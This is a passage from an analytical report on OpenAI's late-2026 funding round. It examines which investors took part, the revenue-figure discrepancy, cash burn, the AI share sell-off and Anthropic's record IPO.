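| UAE group, including MGX | MGX co-led in March; amount not published | Several billion dollars | Committed; MGX took part in the first close |
| SoftBank | $64.6 billion in all, including $30 billion in March | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Took part in the first close |
| Coatue | Invested in March; amount not published | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Took part in the first close |
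| T. Rowe Price | Co-led in March; amount not published | No figure | Took part in the first close |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Co-led in March; amount not published | No figure | Expected to invest |
| Sequoia Capital | Invested in March; amount not published | No figure | Expected to invest |
| Founders Fund | Amount not published | No figure | Expected to invest |
| BlackRock | Invested in March; amount not published | No figure | In talks in October |
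| Amazon | $50 billion in March | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| Nvidia | $30 billion in March | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Invested in March; amount not published | Nothing | Not mentioned |

### SoftBank

The most detailed account of who was investing less comes from DealBook, the New York Times's business newsletter, and JRJ's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026) relayed it in Chinese on 6 November. Some of OpenAI's main backers planned to put in less than in earlier rounds. The clearest case was SoftBank, which had been one of OpenAI's most enthusiastic investors and was now discussing hundreds of millions, according to people familiar with the talks.

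Even $900 million would be only 3 percent of what SoftBank invested in March. The $9 billion that OpenAI still needed after the first close was less than one of SoftBank's three installments for the March round, so OpenAI would have reached its reduced target if SoftBank had been willing to pay one more.

SoftBank had practical reasons to hold back even if it still had faith in OpenAI. It had borrowed to pay for its March shares, the last of which it bought on 1 October, and new ones cost about 47 percent more. Its 13 percent stake in OpenAI is also a large investment for one investor to have in a single company.

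SoftBank also did not need to spend much to keep most of its influence. Keeping its stake at 13 percent through a $20 billion round would have taken about $2.6 billion. Investing $500 million would still leave it with about 12.8 percent.

SoftBank also had a reason to invest something, because a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's valuation would cost it about $1.6 billion on paper. A check of a few hundred million dollars is cheap by comparison if it helps a struggling round succeed. It also spares OpenAI from having to explain why its largest backer in earlier rounds stayed out. SoftBank's participation is therefore weak evidence that it considered $1.25 trillion a good price.

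It is not completely certain that SoftBank has paid. DealBook described SoftBank as still in talks on the day of the first close. Bloomberg's sources, relayed by 凤凰网, named Coatue and T. Rowe Price as investors in the first close and listed SoftBank separately, among other investors in the round. But *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* quoted two investors who said SoftBank and MGX had participated. These accounts are consistent if Bloomberg's sources knew only some of the names and DealBook's description was a few days old. No report gives the amount SoftBank paid.

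### Coatue

Coatue, a New York firm that invests in listed and private technology companies, was more prominent in the early reports. On 22 October CNBC's sources said that UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue. Bloomberg reported only that Coatue was in talks to co-lead, according to Dina. By 30 October the Financial Times was describing it only as one of several firms that planned to invest.

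Coatue may have co-led the round, but the reports don't confirm it. A lead investor doesn't have to invest the most. Still, two people told DealBook that Coatue was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars, and $500 million, for example, would be 2.5 percent of a $20 billion round. If Coatue did negotiate the price, it had much less of its own money at stake than the UAE group.

JRJ presents Coatue, like SoftBank, as an existing investor that was cutting back. The evidence for this is thin, because there is no published figure for Coatue's investment in March, and what is known about that round points slightly the other way. Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in $12 billion, of which $3 billion or more came from individuals. That leaves at most $9 billion from the 25 other institutions OpenAI named, or $360 million each on average. If Coatue put in an average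 amount in March and is now investing $500 million, it has increased its investment.

The average could be misleading, since a few of the 25 probably put in far more than the rest. But "hundreds of millions" is a normal sum for a financial investor in OpenAI, and looks small mainly in comparison with what SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia invested in March.

### The other funds

T. Rowe Price, which manages mutual funds and retirement savings, is the only other investor that Bloomberg's sources placed in the first close. It had bought OpenAI shares in the employees' share sale of October 2025 and again as a co-lead in March. The amount it invested this time is unknown. If it bought through its mutual funds, the amount may become public, because American mutual funds have to disclose their holdings and the value they put on them, including shares in private companies. Those filings would also give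 outsiders a regular estimate of OpenAI's share price before the listing.

The roles of three venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, are less clear. According to Dina, the Financial Times reported on 30 October that they planned to invest. A week later, Bloomberg's sources counted them among the round's investors but did not say they were in the first close. On 1 December the Financial Times still listed all three as expected participants, according to Faisal.

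The three firms may have signed and be waiting to pay at a second close, which would be normal, since DealBook reported that OpenAI planned to raise the money in two batches. Or they may have paid in November without the press reporting it. If they are waiting, they have already committed to part of the missing $9 billion, though probably not a large part. At $500 million each, they would bring in $1.5 billion, and OpenAI would still need another $7.5 billion.

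Andreessen Horowitz co-led the March round, and none of these reports lists it as a lead in the autumn. We can't tell from this whether it is investing less, since a firm can buy just as many shares without leading a round.

The role of BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, is the least clear. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had talked to it about the round, but it is not named among the investors in the first close or on the Financial Times's December list. It may have declined, may still be deciding, or may have invested without being named. Talks are not a commitment, so if BlackRock did not invest, that would not be a withdrawal.

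### Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft

Several March investors are not among those named for the autumn round, including Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, TPG and D. E. Shaw Ventures.

They may still have invested, because the published lists are incomplete. The Financial Times's December list of participants omits T. Rowe Price, although Bloomberg's sources said the firm had taken part in the first close a month earlier.

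Amazon and Nvidia are unlikely to have made another very large investment. The Financial Times and DealBook both reported that the UAE group would probably be the largest investor, with a commitment in the billions. Amazon or Nvidia could still have invested less than the UAE group, but another $30 billion or $50 billion would be more than the whole round.

OpenAI was therefore trying to raise $20 billion largely without the three companies that had supplied nine tenths of its money in March. In this respect, the autumn targets were harder to reach, although they were smaller. Unless a new large investor replaced those companies, the financial institutions and individuals that supplied $12 billion in March would have had to invest considerably more, at a higher price.

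### Withdrawals, reduced commitments and smaller investments

Headlines about investors "pulling back" from OpenAI can describe several different decisions:

- An investor that withdraws has promised money for this round and then provides none.
- An investor that reduces its commitment has promised a sum for this round and then lowers it.
- An investor that makes a smaller investment than last time may never have offered more for this round.

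Some investors reduced their commitments by the 30 October deadline, but Dina, who relays the Financial Times's report, doesn't name them or give the amounts. A few may have withdrawn entirely.

SoftBank is known only to have invested less than last time. It paid all of the $30 billion it committed to the March round, so the drop to a few hundred million was not a cut to that commitment. There is no report of what SoftBank first offered in the autumn, if it offered anything before the talks that DealBook described.

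A company can also give investors less than they ask for, but OpenAI had little reason to do so because it had so few buyers.

This distinction affects how much the shortfall can tell us about investors' opinion of OpenAI. A fund that promises $500 million and then pays $200 million has changed its mind, either about OpenAI or about how much risk it can take in a falling market. But one that invested $30 billion in the spring and $500 million in the autumn may already have bought most of what it wanted. OpenAI seems to have had both kinds of shortfall, but almost all the evidence about named investors is of the second kind.

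### The UAE group

The UAE group took the role that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had played in March, on a smaller scale. Its best-known member is MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had talked to several UAE funds, but the others have not been named. DealBook's sources said the group had committed to invest billions of dollars and would probably be the round's largest investor.

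"Billions" could mean $2 billion or $9 billion, but the first close allows a rough guess at which is closer. If SoftBank and Coatue each put in less than $1 billion of that close's $11 billion, other investors supplied more than $9 billion. T. Rowe Price was one of them, but it is unlikely to have supplied most of that alone, because in March it was among the 25 institutions that together put in less than $9 billion. Either the UAE group paid a large part of the $11 billion or several investors who haven't been publicly named put in substantial amounts. The first explanation is simpler and agrees with what the Financial Times and DealBook reported.

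This guess assumes that the group paid most of its commitment in November. The reports show only that MGX took part. It could have paid some of its share then and kept the rest for the second close, in which case some of the missing $9 billion would already be promised to OpenAI.

### The option to lease computing capacity

The Financial Times's report of 30 October gave more detail than CNBC's earlier one about the computing deal that OpenAI was negotiating with the UAE. Dina writes that OpenAI would get an option to lease new capacity in the region as part of the funding deal. This links the lease to the investment more closely than CNBC's report did, but it doesn't establish that the investors would have refused to buy shares without the lease.

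An option to lease lets OpenAI rent data centers on agreed terms but doesn't require it to. The reports don't give the capacity, the rent, the length of the lease or the owner of the buildings.

Such an arrangement can tie an investment to later spending. Suppose, using invented figures, that the UAE group pays $5 billion for shares, and OpenAI then rents a data center from a company with the same owners for $1 billion a year over ten years. After five years, OpenAI would have paid that company as much as the group invested.

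Most of the rent goes on chips, buildings and electricity, so only the profit offsets what the owners paid for their shares. If they keep 20 percent of the rent as profit, they make $2 billion over the ten years. They could then regard themselves as having paid a net $3 billion for $5 billion of shares, as if they had bought at a valuation of $750 billion instead of $1.25 trillion.

The usual objection to these deals, based on that calculation, is that a supplier's expected profit raises the share price and makes the company look more valuable than it is. A second objection is that an investor owning both the shares and the data centers loses twice if OpenAI runs into trouble, because the shares fall in value just as an important tenant becomes unable to pay.

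One argument for the arrangement is that OpenAI needs computing capacity anyway, and $1 billion a year adds little to its plan to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. If it would have rented similar data centers at a similar price from someone else, it loses nothing by renting from a shareholder. The owners also gain little if they could have found another tenant on the same terms. In that case, the $2 billion of profit in the example is unrelated to the shares, and the group really did invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

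The argument therefore depends on whether the rent is fair. An option is much less worrying here than a binding contract, because OpenAI can decline to use it if the rent is too high. If the rent is low, the investors would be giving OpenAI a benefit, and so would have in effect paid slightly more for their shares than the headline price. By contrast, when Amazon invested in February, OpenAI agreed to expand its cloud contracts with Amazon.

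However, OpenAI may not be entirely free to decline. If the UAE group is its largest new investor and OpenAI hopes to raise more money from it, refusing to rent the group's data centers would be awkward. The option gives OpenAI less protection the more it needs the group's goodwill.

Coatue and T. Rowe Price are buying in the same round, which offers some reassurance about the price. Neither has a reported computing deal with OpenAI, and investors with nothing else to gain should have stayed away if the UAE group had pushed the valuation far above what the shares alone were worth. Many apparently did stay away, since OpenAI couldn't fill the round.

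The location of the data centers also matters, because they can't be moved in a crisis. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi’s ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that when Altman visited Abu Dhabi at the beginning of November, oil markets were worried about new American attacks on Iran and retaliation by Tehran, and ExxonMobil and Chevron had just cancelled their executives' trips to an oil conference there because of security concerns. This is another reason for OpenAI to prefer an option, which lets it wait before relying on the region for more of its computing.

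### The agreement with ADNOC and G42

On 2 November, OpenAI announced an agreement with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The announcement came three days after the deadline for investors to sign and four days before the first close. The agreement is mainly a sale of OpenAI's products, not the computing deal.

Under the agreement, ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents. According to *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents will use ADNOC's industrial data, first to plan the development of oil and gas fields. ADNOC says this could shorten the process from months to hours. The agreement lasts several years, and the companies did not disclose its value.

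The agents will run on computers in the UAE that G42 provides. G42, a founding partner of MGX, is also building OpenAI's Stargate data center there. So a small group of Abu Dhabi institutions includes an investor in OpenAI, a builder of its data centers and a new customer.

Neither Stanciuc nor Reuters connects the agreement with the funding round. The timing and the overlap between the companies suggest a link, but large companies often save announcements for a chief executive's visit, and the agreement would make commercial sense for ADNOC even if no one in Abu Dhabi owned OpenAI shares.

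It was one of four agreements that OpenAI signed with Abu Dhabi organizations that day. They covered government, energy and investment, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان ويشهد توقيع اتفاقيات* (2026), which carried the state news agency's account. The agency was listing sectors, so "investment" could mean an investment in OpenAI, but it could equally mean that an Abu Dhabi investment company will use OpenAI's software, as ADNOC will.

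If there is a link, it raises a different concern from the one raised by the data center lease. When an investor's sister companies buy a company's products, they increase that company's revenue, which helps to justify the price the investor paid. Without a figure for the ADNOC agreement, it is impossible to tell whether the agreement would noticeably increase OpenAI's revenue.

### Family offices and wealthy individuals

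At the end of October, OpenAI told shareholders that over the following weeks it would raise the rest of the money, which funds had not supplied, from family offices and wealthy individuals, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026). A family office is a private firm that manages one rich family's money. Some are as large as an investment fund and can decide faster because they have no outside clients.

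Bloomberg reported on 6 November that OpenAI was also working with investment banks to reach wealthy clients and retail investors. In the United States, companies sell private shares mostly to accredited investors. Individuals generally qualify if they have a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000. Other retail investors can normally take part only through a fund.

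To raise $9 billion this way, OpenAI would need 90 family offices investing $100 million each, or 9,000 individuals investing $1 million each. It had raised more than $3 billion from individuals in March, so the plan wasn't absurd, but those buyers were joining a round that was already successful.

By December there was little sign of similar enthusiasm. The adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client was interested, which is striking for a company as famous as OpenAI, though the adviser may not have had many clients. If even one in ten wealthy clients generally wanted the shares, an adviser with 30 clients would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding no interest. This assumes that clients decide independently, and in practice they may all have been following the same advice.

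Banks may have had more success finding investors. A bank that sells OpenAI's shares now could hope for a bigger role in its stock market listing, which would bring large fees. Independent advisers don't have that incentive to recommend the round. The reports include no figure for how much the banks have raised.

Faisal also quotes the same adviser describing "arm twisting" of existing investors, which could mean anything from repeated phone calls to a threat of being left out of future share sales. The adviser, who works with wealthy individuals, may have heard about this secondhand. But the remark fits the list of participants, mostly firms that already owned OpenAI shares and would have lost money on paper if the round had failed. Landymore notes that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI usually had little trouble raising more than it asked for, so having to press its own shareholders would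 be a marked change.

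## OpenAI's revenue, losses and need for cash

According to Landymore, investors complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was using cash too quickly. Both complaints had some basis. The press had been reporting annualized revenue of $70 billion, but in October it emerged that the figure was about $50 billion. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the year's cash use about 80 percent above the company's earlier forecast.

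### Two figures for the same month

In late September, as OpenAI began pitching the round at $1.4 trillion, several outlets reported that its annualized revenue was about $70 billion, based on information it had given investors. On 8 October the Financial Times put the figure at close to $50 billion for the end of September. The newspaper based this on documents OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

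OpenAI's annualized revenue figure fell by $20 billion because the company had counted its sales in two ways, not because it had lost business. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference with a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. If the provider keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and $30 as an expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own $70 share as revenue. Both companies are left with $70. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer. For the $70 billion figure, OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue to match Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

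This explanation comes from unnamed people. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the gap, and in December it declined to tell Fortune how it calculates annualized revenue.

The accounting difference can explain a gap of $20 billion only if OpenAI's partners keep a large share of what customers pay. Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16 percent, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. At that rate, OpenAI would need $125 billion of partner sales to produce the gap, more than its total sales on either count. Even if all $70 billion of sales came through partners, they would have to keep 29 percent. OpenAI sells many subscriptions directly, so the percentage would have to be higher. If partner sales were $25 billion, for example, partners would have to keep 80 percent.

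That is possible, since a partner that runs the models on its own computers and sells them under its own name might pass on only a small share of the revenue. But OpenAI has not published the split, and Reuters' source said only that the comparison with Anthropic was the main reason for the gap, so something else may account for part of it.

The $50 billion figure is easier to check. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had grown 77 percent in the third quarter. Growth of 77 percent to $50 billion implies about $28 billion at the end of June. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $27 billion, and about $10 billion in the third, an annual rate of $40 billion. Both are about what one would expect if annualized revenue rose from $28 billion to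 $50 billion during the third quarter.

Accounts differ on when investors heard the higher figure. Wheatley dates press reports of it to August, and Landymore writes that OpenAI gave investors the lower figure in September, a month after the higher one. Reuters and Mills both date the higher figure to September and are probably right, because both figures describe September's revenue, which OpenAI could only have forecast in August. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also describes the $70 billion as a figure for September.

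OpenAI gave investors two very different figures for that timing within a few weeks, while asking them for $30 billion. Reuters reported that OpenAI gave the figures at separate events. An investor with access to the accounts could probably have worked out the difference, but one who had heard only the first figure had good reason to feel misled.

### The price compared with revenue

Investors often compare fast-growing companies by dividing the valuation by annualized revenue. The result for OpenAI depends heavily on which revenue figure they use:

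| Valuation | Using $70 billion | Using $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 20 times revenue | 28 times revenue |
| $1.25 trillion | 18 times revenue | 25 times revenue |

Based on the figures in headlines, OpenAI's target valuation went from 20 times revenue to 25 times, because OpenAI cut the target by 11 percent while the revenue figure fell by 29 percent. At 20 times the lower revenue figure, the target would have been $1 trillion.

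An investor who had taken the $70 billion to be OpenAI's own revenue would have found on 8 October that the shares cost 40 percent more per dollar of revenue than they had seemed to. The price cut two weeks later made up for less than half of the difference.

But the comparison doesn't show that the shares became more expensive, because OpenAI's business in September was the same under either method. Under a single method, the multiple fell by 11 percent, as did the price. The comparison also doesn't show that the revision caused the price cut. The timing is consistent with that, but OpenAI kept its asking price at $1.4 trillion for about two weeks after the Financial Times's report, and the accounts of investors pushing back don't include their reasons.

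Relative to revenue, the autumn valuation was lower than the one in March, because revenue had since grown faster than the valuation. The Stack reported that OpenAI was generating $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion a year, so its pre-money valuation of $730 billion was about 30 times revenue.

A $1.25 trillion valuation is 36 times the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI recently told investors to expect in 2026, and 12 times the roughly $105 billion it told them to expect in 2027. An investor who believes the 2027 forecast could reasonably think the shares are cheap for a company growing so fast. One who expects revenue to stay near $50 billion would be paying 25 times revenue for a company that isn't growing and loses money.

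### Fast growth in the summer, none in the autumn

OpenAI could show strong growth when it began the round. Reuters reported that its annualized revenue was $20 billion at the start of the year, so revenue had grown to two and a half times that level in nine months. According to JRJ, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying users.

Sales to businesses grew fastest, rising 107 percent in the third quarter by the measure OpenAI gave investors. On 5 November Reuters reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said businesses now accounted for most of the company's sales. This is plausible given the growth rates. If businesses brought in exactly half of annualized revenue at the end of September, their share three months earlier was about 43 percent, and the rest of the company's revenue grew by about 55 percent over the quarter.

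Businesses can spend far more on AI than individuals with monthly subscriptions, especially when they use it to write software or run agents. The shift toward business customers supports OpenAI's case for further growth, but it also makes OpenAI more dependent on customers who compare models closely and can move their work to a competitor.

Growth then stopped, at least for a while. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That was about 20 percent below the company's internal expectation, which implies it expected around $62 billion. The newspaper's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending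 as much as OpenAI hoped, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

OpenAI can miss that internal target and still come close to the forecast it gave investors for 2026. Annualized revenue of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, and the forecast requires nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter. Either OpenAI gave investors a cautious forecast or it had already accounted for the slowdown.

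The forecast for 2027 is much more demanding. Starting from $50 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 11 percent a month to reach $105 billion for the year. It grew about 21 percent a month in the third quarter and hardly at all in the next two months, when OpenAI was trying to fill the round. Two months are too few to establish a trend, particularly if customers are waiting for a better model.

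Advertising may help. Its annualized revenue has reached $3 billion, 박 reports, up from $100 million in March, and OpenAI plans to expand it. Advertisements earn money from the large majority of ChatGPT users, who pay nothing but whose questions still cost money to answer.

### Operating loss and cash burn

OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including stock-based pay, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by The News International. Anthropic lost $567 million on the same measure. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, so its operating costs must have been about $23.5 billion.

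Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in, before counting money from investors or lenders. It can be higher or lower than the operating loss. When OpenAI pays employees in shares, the accounts show a cost but the company spends no cash. When it buys equipment, it spends the cash at once, but the accounts spread the cost over several years.

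OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that it burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. The 2026 forecast is now $45 billion, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three quarters, an average of $13.8 billion each. The Information reported that spending accelerated sharply in the second half, so the current rate is probably higher than that average.

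OpenAI's forecast cash burn rose by $20 billion even though it raised its 2026 revenue forecast by about 16 percent, or $5 billion. If customers pay promptly, this means OpenAI expects to spend about $25 billion more cash than it planned in February. JRJ attributes the pressure on its cash to computing contracts and hardware projects, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

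Computing is by far the largest commitment. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, and a later forecast, also reported by The Information, was about $750 billion. 杨 describes the later figure as the cost of computing agreements, while JRJ describes it as planned spending, which a company can cut more easily than it can get out of a contract. Over five years, $750 billion averages $150 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026.

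OpenAI defended this approach in March with what it called a flywheel, in which more computing produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more computing. It expected this to increase both revenue and cash flow. The summer's growth is consistent with the first part of the argument. The risk, as with GPT-6.2, is that OpenAI has to pay for the computing whether or not customers like the resulting model.

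### How long the new money would last

The table shows how long each amount would cover OpenAI's losses or cash burn if it had no other money. The second row uses the average for April to December 2026, and the third uses OpenAI's forecast of $40 billion for 2027.

| Measure | Per quarter | $11 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | 2.4 months | 4.4 months | 6.7 months |
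| Cash burn, rest of 2026 | $13.8 billion | 2.4 months | 4.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Forecast cash burn, 2027 | $10 billion | 3.3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The cash figures are the better guide to how soon the money would run out. The first two rows are almost the same only because the operating loss and average cash burn happened to be similar.

The cut in the target from $30 billion to $20 billion therefore equals two to three months of OpenAI's cash burn. Its forecast burn for 2026 has also risen by $20 billion since February, so raising the full $20 billion would only cover that increase.

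### Whether OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI also held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to JRJ's account of a report by The Information. A source familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and 박, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter. Both figures may be right if the lower one is only a rough minimum or excludes short-term investments.

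Much of this cash must have come from the March round. OpenAI could have received at most $112 billion from that round by the end of September, because SoftBank paid its last $10 billion a day later. If OpenAI burned about $31 billion in the first nine months, up to $81 billion was left. It would have needed at least $19 billion more to hold $100 billion, and SoftBank's payment of $22.5 billion in late December 2025 could have covered that. To hold $130 billion, it would have needed at least $49 billion from older cash or borrowing.

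By OpenAI's own forecasts, it had enough cash to reach a listing in 2027 without the autumn round. The September balance plus SoftBank's October payment, minus forecast cash burn of about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, leaves $56 billion to $86 billion at the end of 2027. This is the best argument for the company's description of the round as an "opportunistic" bridge. OpenAI could raise money while investors were offering a high price, give up less than 2 percent of the company, and list when it chose.

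In July OpenAI showed investors a projection that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If that total still holds, about $247 billion of the cash burn remained at the end of September. OpenAI's cash would cover only part of this, and it would need another $107 billion to $137 billion by 2030.

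OpenAI doesn't have to raise all of that by selling shares privately. It could raise a large part through a stock market listing, and it also plans to borrow. But Dina reports that borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because the major agencies have not given it a credit rating. A company in that position has good reason to sell shares early, before lenders or stock market investors can see that it is short of cash.

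OpenAI's conduct during the round also suggests that it wanted the money quite badly. It lowered its price, accepted a smaller target, extended its deadline and turned to wealthy individuals, whereas a company only taking advantage of a high price could have stopped when the price fell. OpenAI may have continued partly to avoid the embarrassment of abandoning a widely reported round shortly before a listing. It may also have been worried about its own forecasts, having just underestimated one year's cash burn by $20 billion.

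The forecast that OpenAI will burn $40 billion in 2027 assumes that its revenue triples. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $75 billion and end the year with between $21 billion and $51 billion, not counting the autumn round. It could burn less than that, because some costs would fall if customers used its models less, and it could delay some projects. But if it had only $21 billion left, another $20 billion would nearly double its cash.

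## The fall in AI shares and Anthropic's stock market listing

While OpenAI was looking for investors, shares in listed AI companies fell and Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. Both made it harder for OpenAI to sell its own shares. But the market had fallen only a little when OpenAI cut its target valuation, and Anthropic listed about three weeks after OpenAI had also cut the amount it wanted to raise.

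### How public share prices affect a private round

Investors judge a private company's price partly by how many times revenue the market pays for listed companies. If listed AI companies fell from 25 times revenue to 22 times, a private company with revenue of $50 billion that had seemed fairly priced at $1.25 trillion would seem worth $1.1 trillion.

Until November, investors had no similar listed company to compare with OpenAI. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, calls Anthropic the first listed company whose only business is making frontier AI models. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses, and SpaceX also builds rockets.

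Falling share prices can also reduce how much a fund can invest in private companies. Suppose a $100 billion fund may hold up to 10 percent of its assets in private companies and already holds $9 billion of them. It can buy another $1 billion. If its listed shares then fall by 10 percent, the whole fund shrinks to $90.9 billion and the limit to $9.09 billion. Its private holdings are still valued at $9 billion, because funds revalue them only occasionally. The fund can now buy just $90 million, even if its managers' opinion of OpenAI hasn't changed.

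A limit on how much a fund can invest in one industry can have the opposite effect, since a fund that has reached its limit for AI can buy more when AI shares fall. But after a sharp fall, many funds would rather lower the limit than invest up to it. A large new listing also uses up part of the limit, so a fund that buys $1 billion of Anthropic shares can invest $1 billion less in other AI companies.

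Listed shares also have the advantage that their owners can sell them on any trading day. Buyers in OpenAI's round will probably have to wait until it lists in 2027 to sell, and investors normally want a lower price in return for waiting. When listed AI shares get cheaper, OpenAI has to lower its share price too to offer the same discount.

### The October sell-off

Press reports use "the Nasdaq" for two indexes. The Nasdaq Composite covers almost every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, while the Nasdaq 100 covers the 100 largest that are not financial companies. Large technology companies dominate both, but the Nasdaq 100 fell further in October.

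The Composite reached its record close on 6 October, a week after Bloomberg reported OpenAI's $1.4 trillion asking price. In the week ending 16 October it fell 4.5 percent, its largest weekly loss since June, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). Chipmakers led the fall as investors worried about how long the rush to build AI data centers would last.

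On 22 October, when CNBC reported that OpenAI had cut its target valuation, the Composite fell another 2.6 percent. Most American shares rose that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), so the fall was mainly in technology shares. Investors feared that high interest rates would end the AI boom.

A week later, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its third-quarter net profit had fallen 25 percent to $26.2 billion. Its advertising business had also slowed (Kitson, 2026, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*). On 29 October its shares fell 12.6 percent, and it lost nearly $500 billion in market value (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*). That loss was about 40 percent of OpenAI's stated valuation.

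Alphabet's shares fell despite strong demand for its AI services. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that its cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but that it had spent more on equipment in the quarter than the cash its operations brought in. This was bad news for OpenAI, which also needs investors to accept heavy spending on computing now for profits later. Alphabet can at least pay for much of its own spending from its existing business.

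Intel and Amazon published disappointing results that evening. On Friday 30 October, OpenAI's deadline, the Composite fell 2.9 percent, leaving it 7.8 percent below its record close. Intel's shares fell 28.6 percent and an index of chipmakers fell 7.2 percent, according to *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026), a Reuters report in Times of Oman. Oliver Pursche of Wealthspire Advisors told Reuters that the week had been about AI's future and "whether there will be a positive return on investment and if so, how quickly".

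The Nasdaq 100 was by then 10 percent below its October high, a drop that investors call a correction, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Logs October Slide as Chip and AI Stocks Weaken* (2026).

AI shares had their worst day in the first week of November, after both of OpenAI's cuts. Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026), published on 6 November, reports that the Nasdaq had its biggest one-day drop in 19 months, with Nvidia down 9 percent and AMD and Micron down more than 17 percent. The index was probably the Nasdaq Composite, because the Nasdaq 100 had already entered a correction in October. Investors paid OpenAI its $11 billion at about the same time, though they had probably signed contracts by then.

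### Anthropic's listing

Dina, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on Monday 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline. It added its third-quarter results on 2 November.

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, cites a Financial Times calculation that this valued the company at $1.49 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have the right to acquire. That was 25 percent less than the valuation of about $2 trillion that investors had expected over the summer.

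In the last weeks before the listing, however, demand was strong. Anthropic had offered its shares at $70 to $78, valuing the company at roughly $1.26 trillion to $1.40 trillion. By the Sunday before pricing, investors had ordered almost seven times as many shares as it was offering. Unlike OpenAI, which had lowered its price, Anthropic then raised its price above the range and increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million.

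Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from $68 billion to almost $120 billion, mainly because they count different shares:

| Sum | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $68 billion | The 825 million shares first planned, at $83 each |
| $79.4 billion | New shares that Anthropic itself sold at pricing |
| $81 billion | All 980 million shares, including about $2 billion sold by existing shareholders |
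| $93.5 billion | The above, plus 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| $119.5 billion | The above, plus a private sale to seven companies |

The last two figures are final and come from the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026) on 20 November. The IPO raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. With the private sale, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. Landymore still used $81 billion in December, which matches the number of shares Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November, before the banks used their option.

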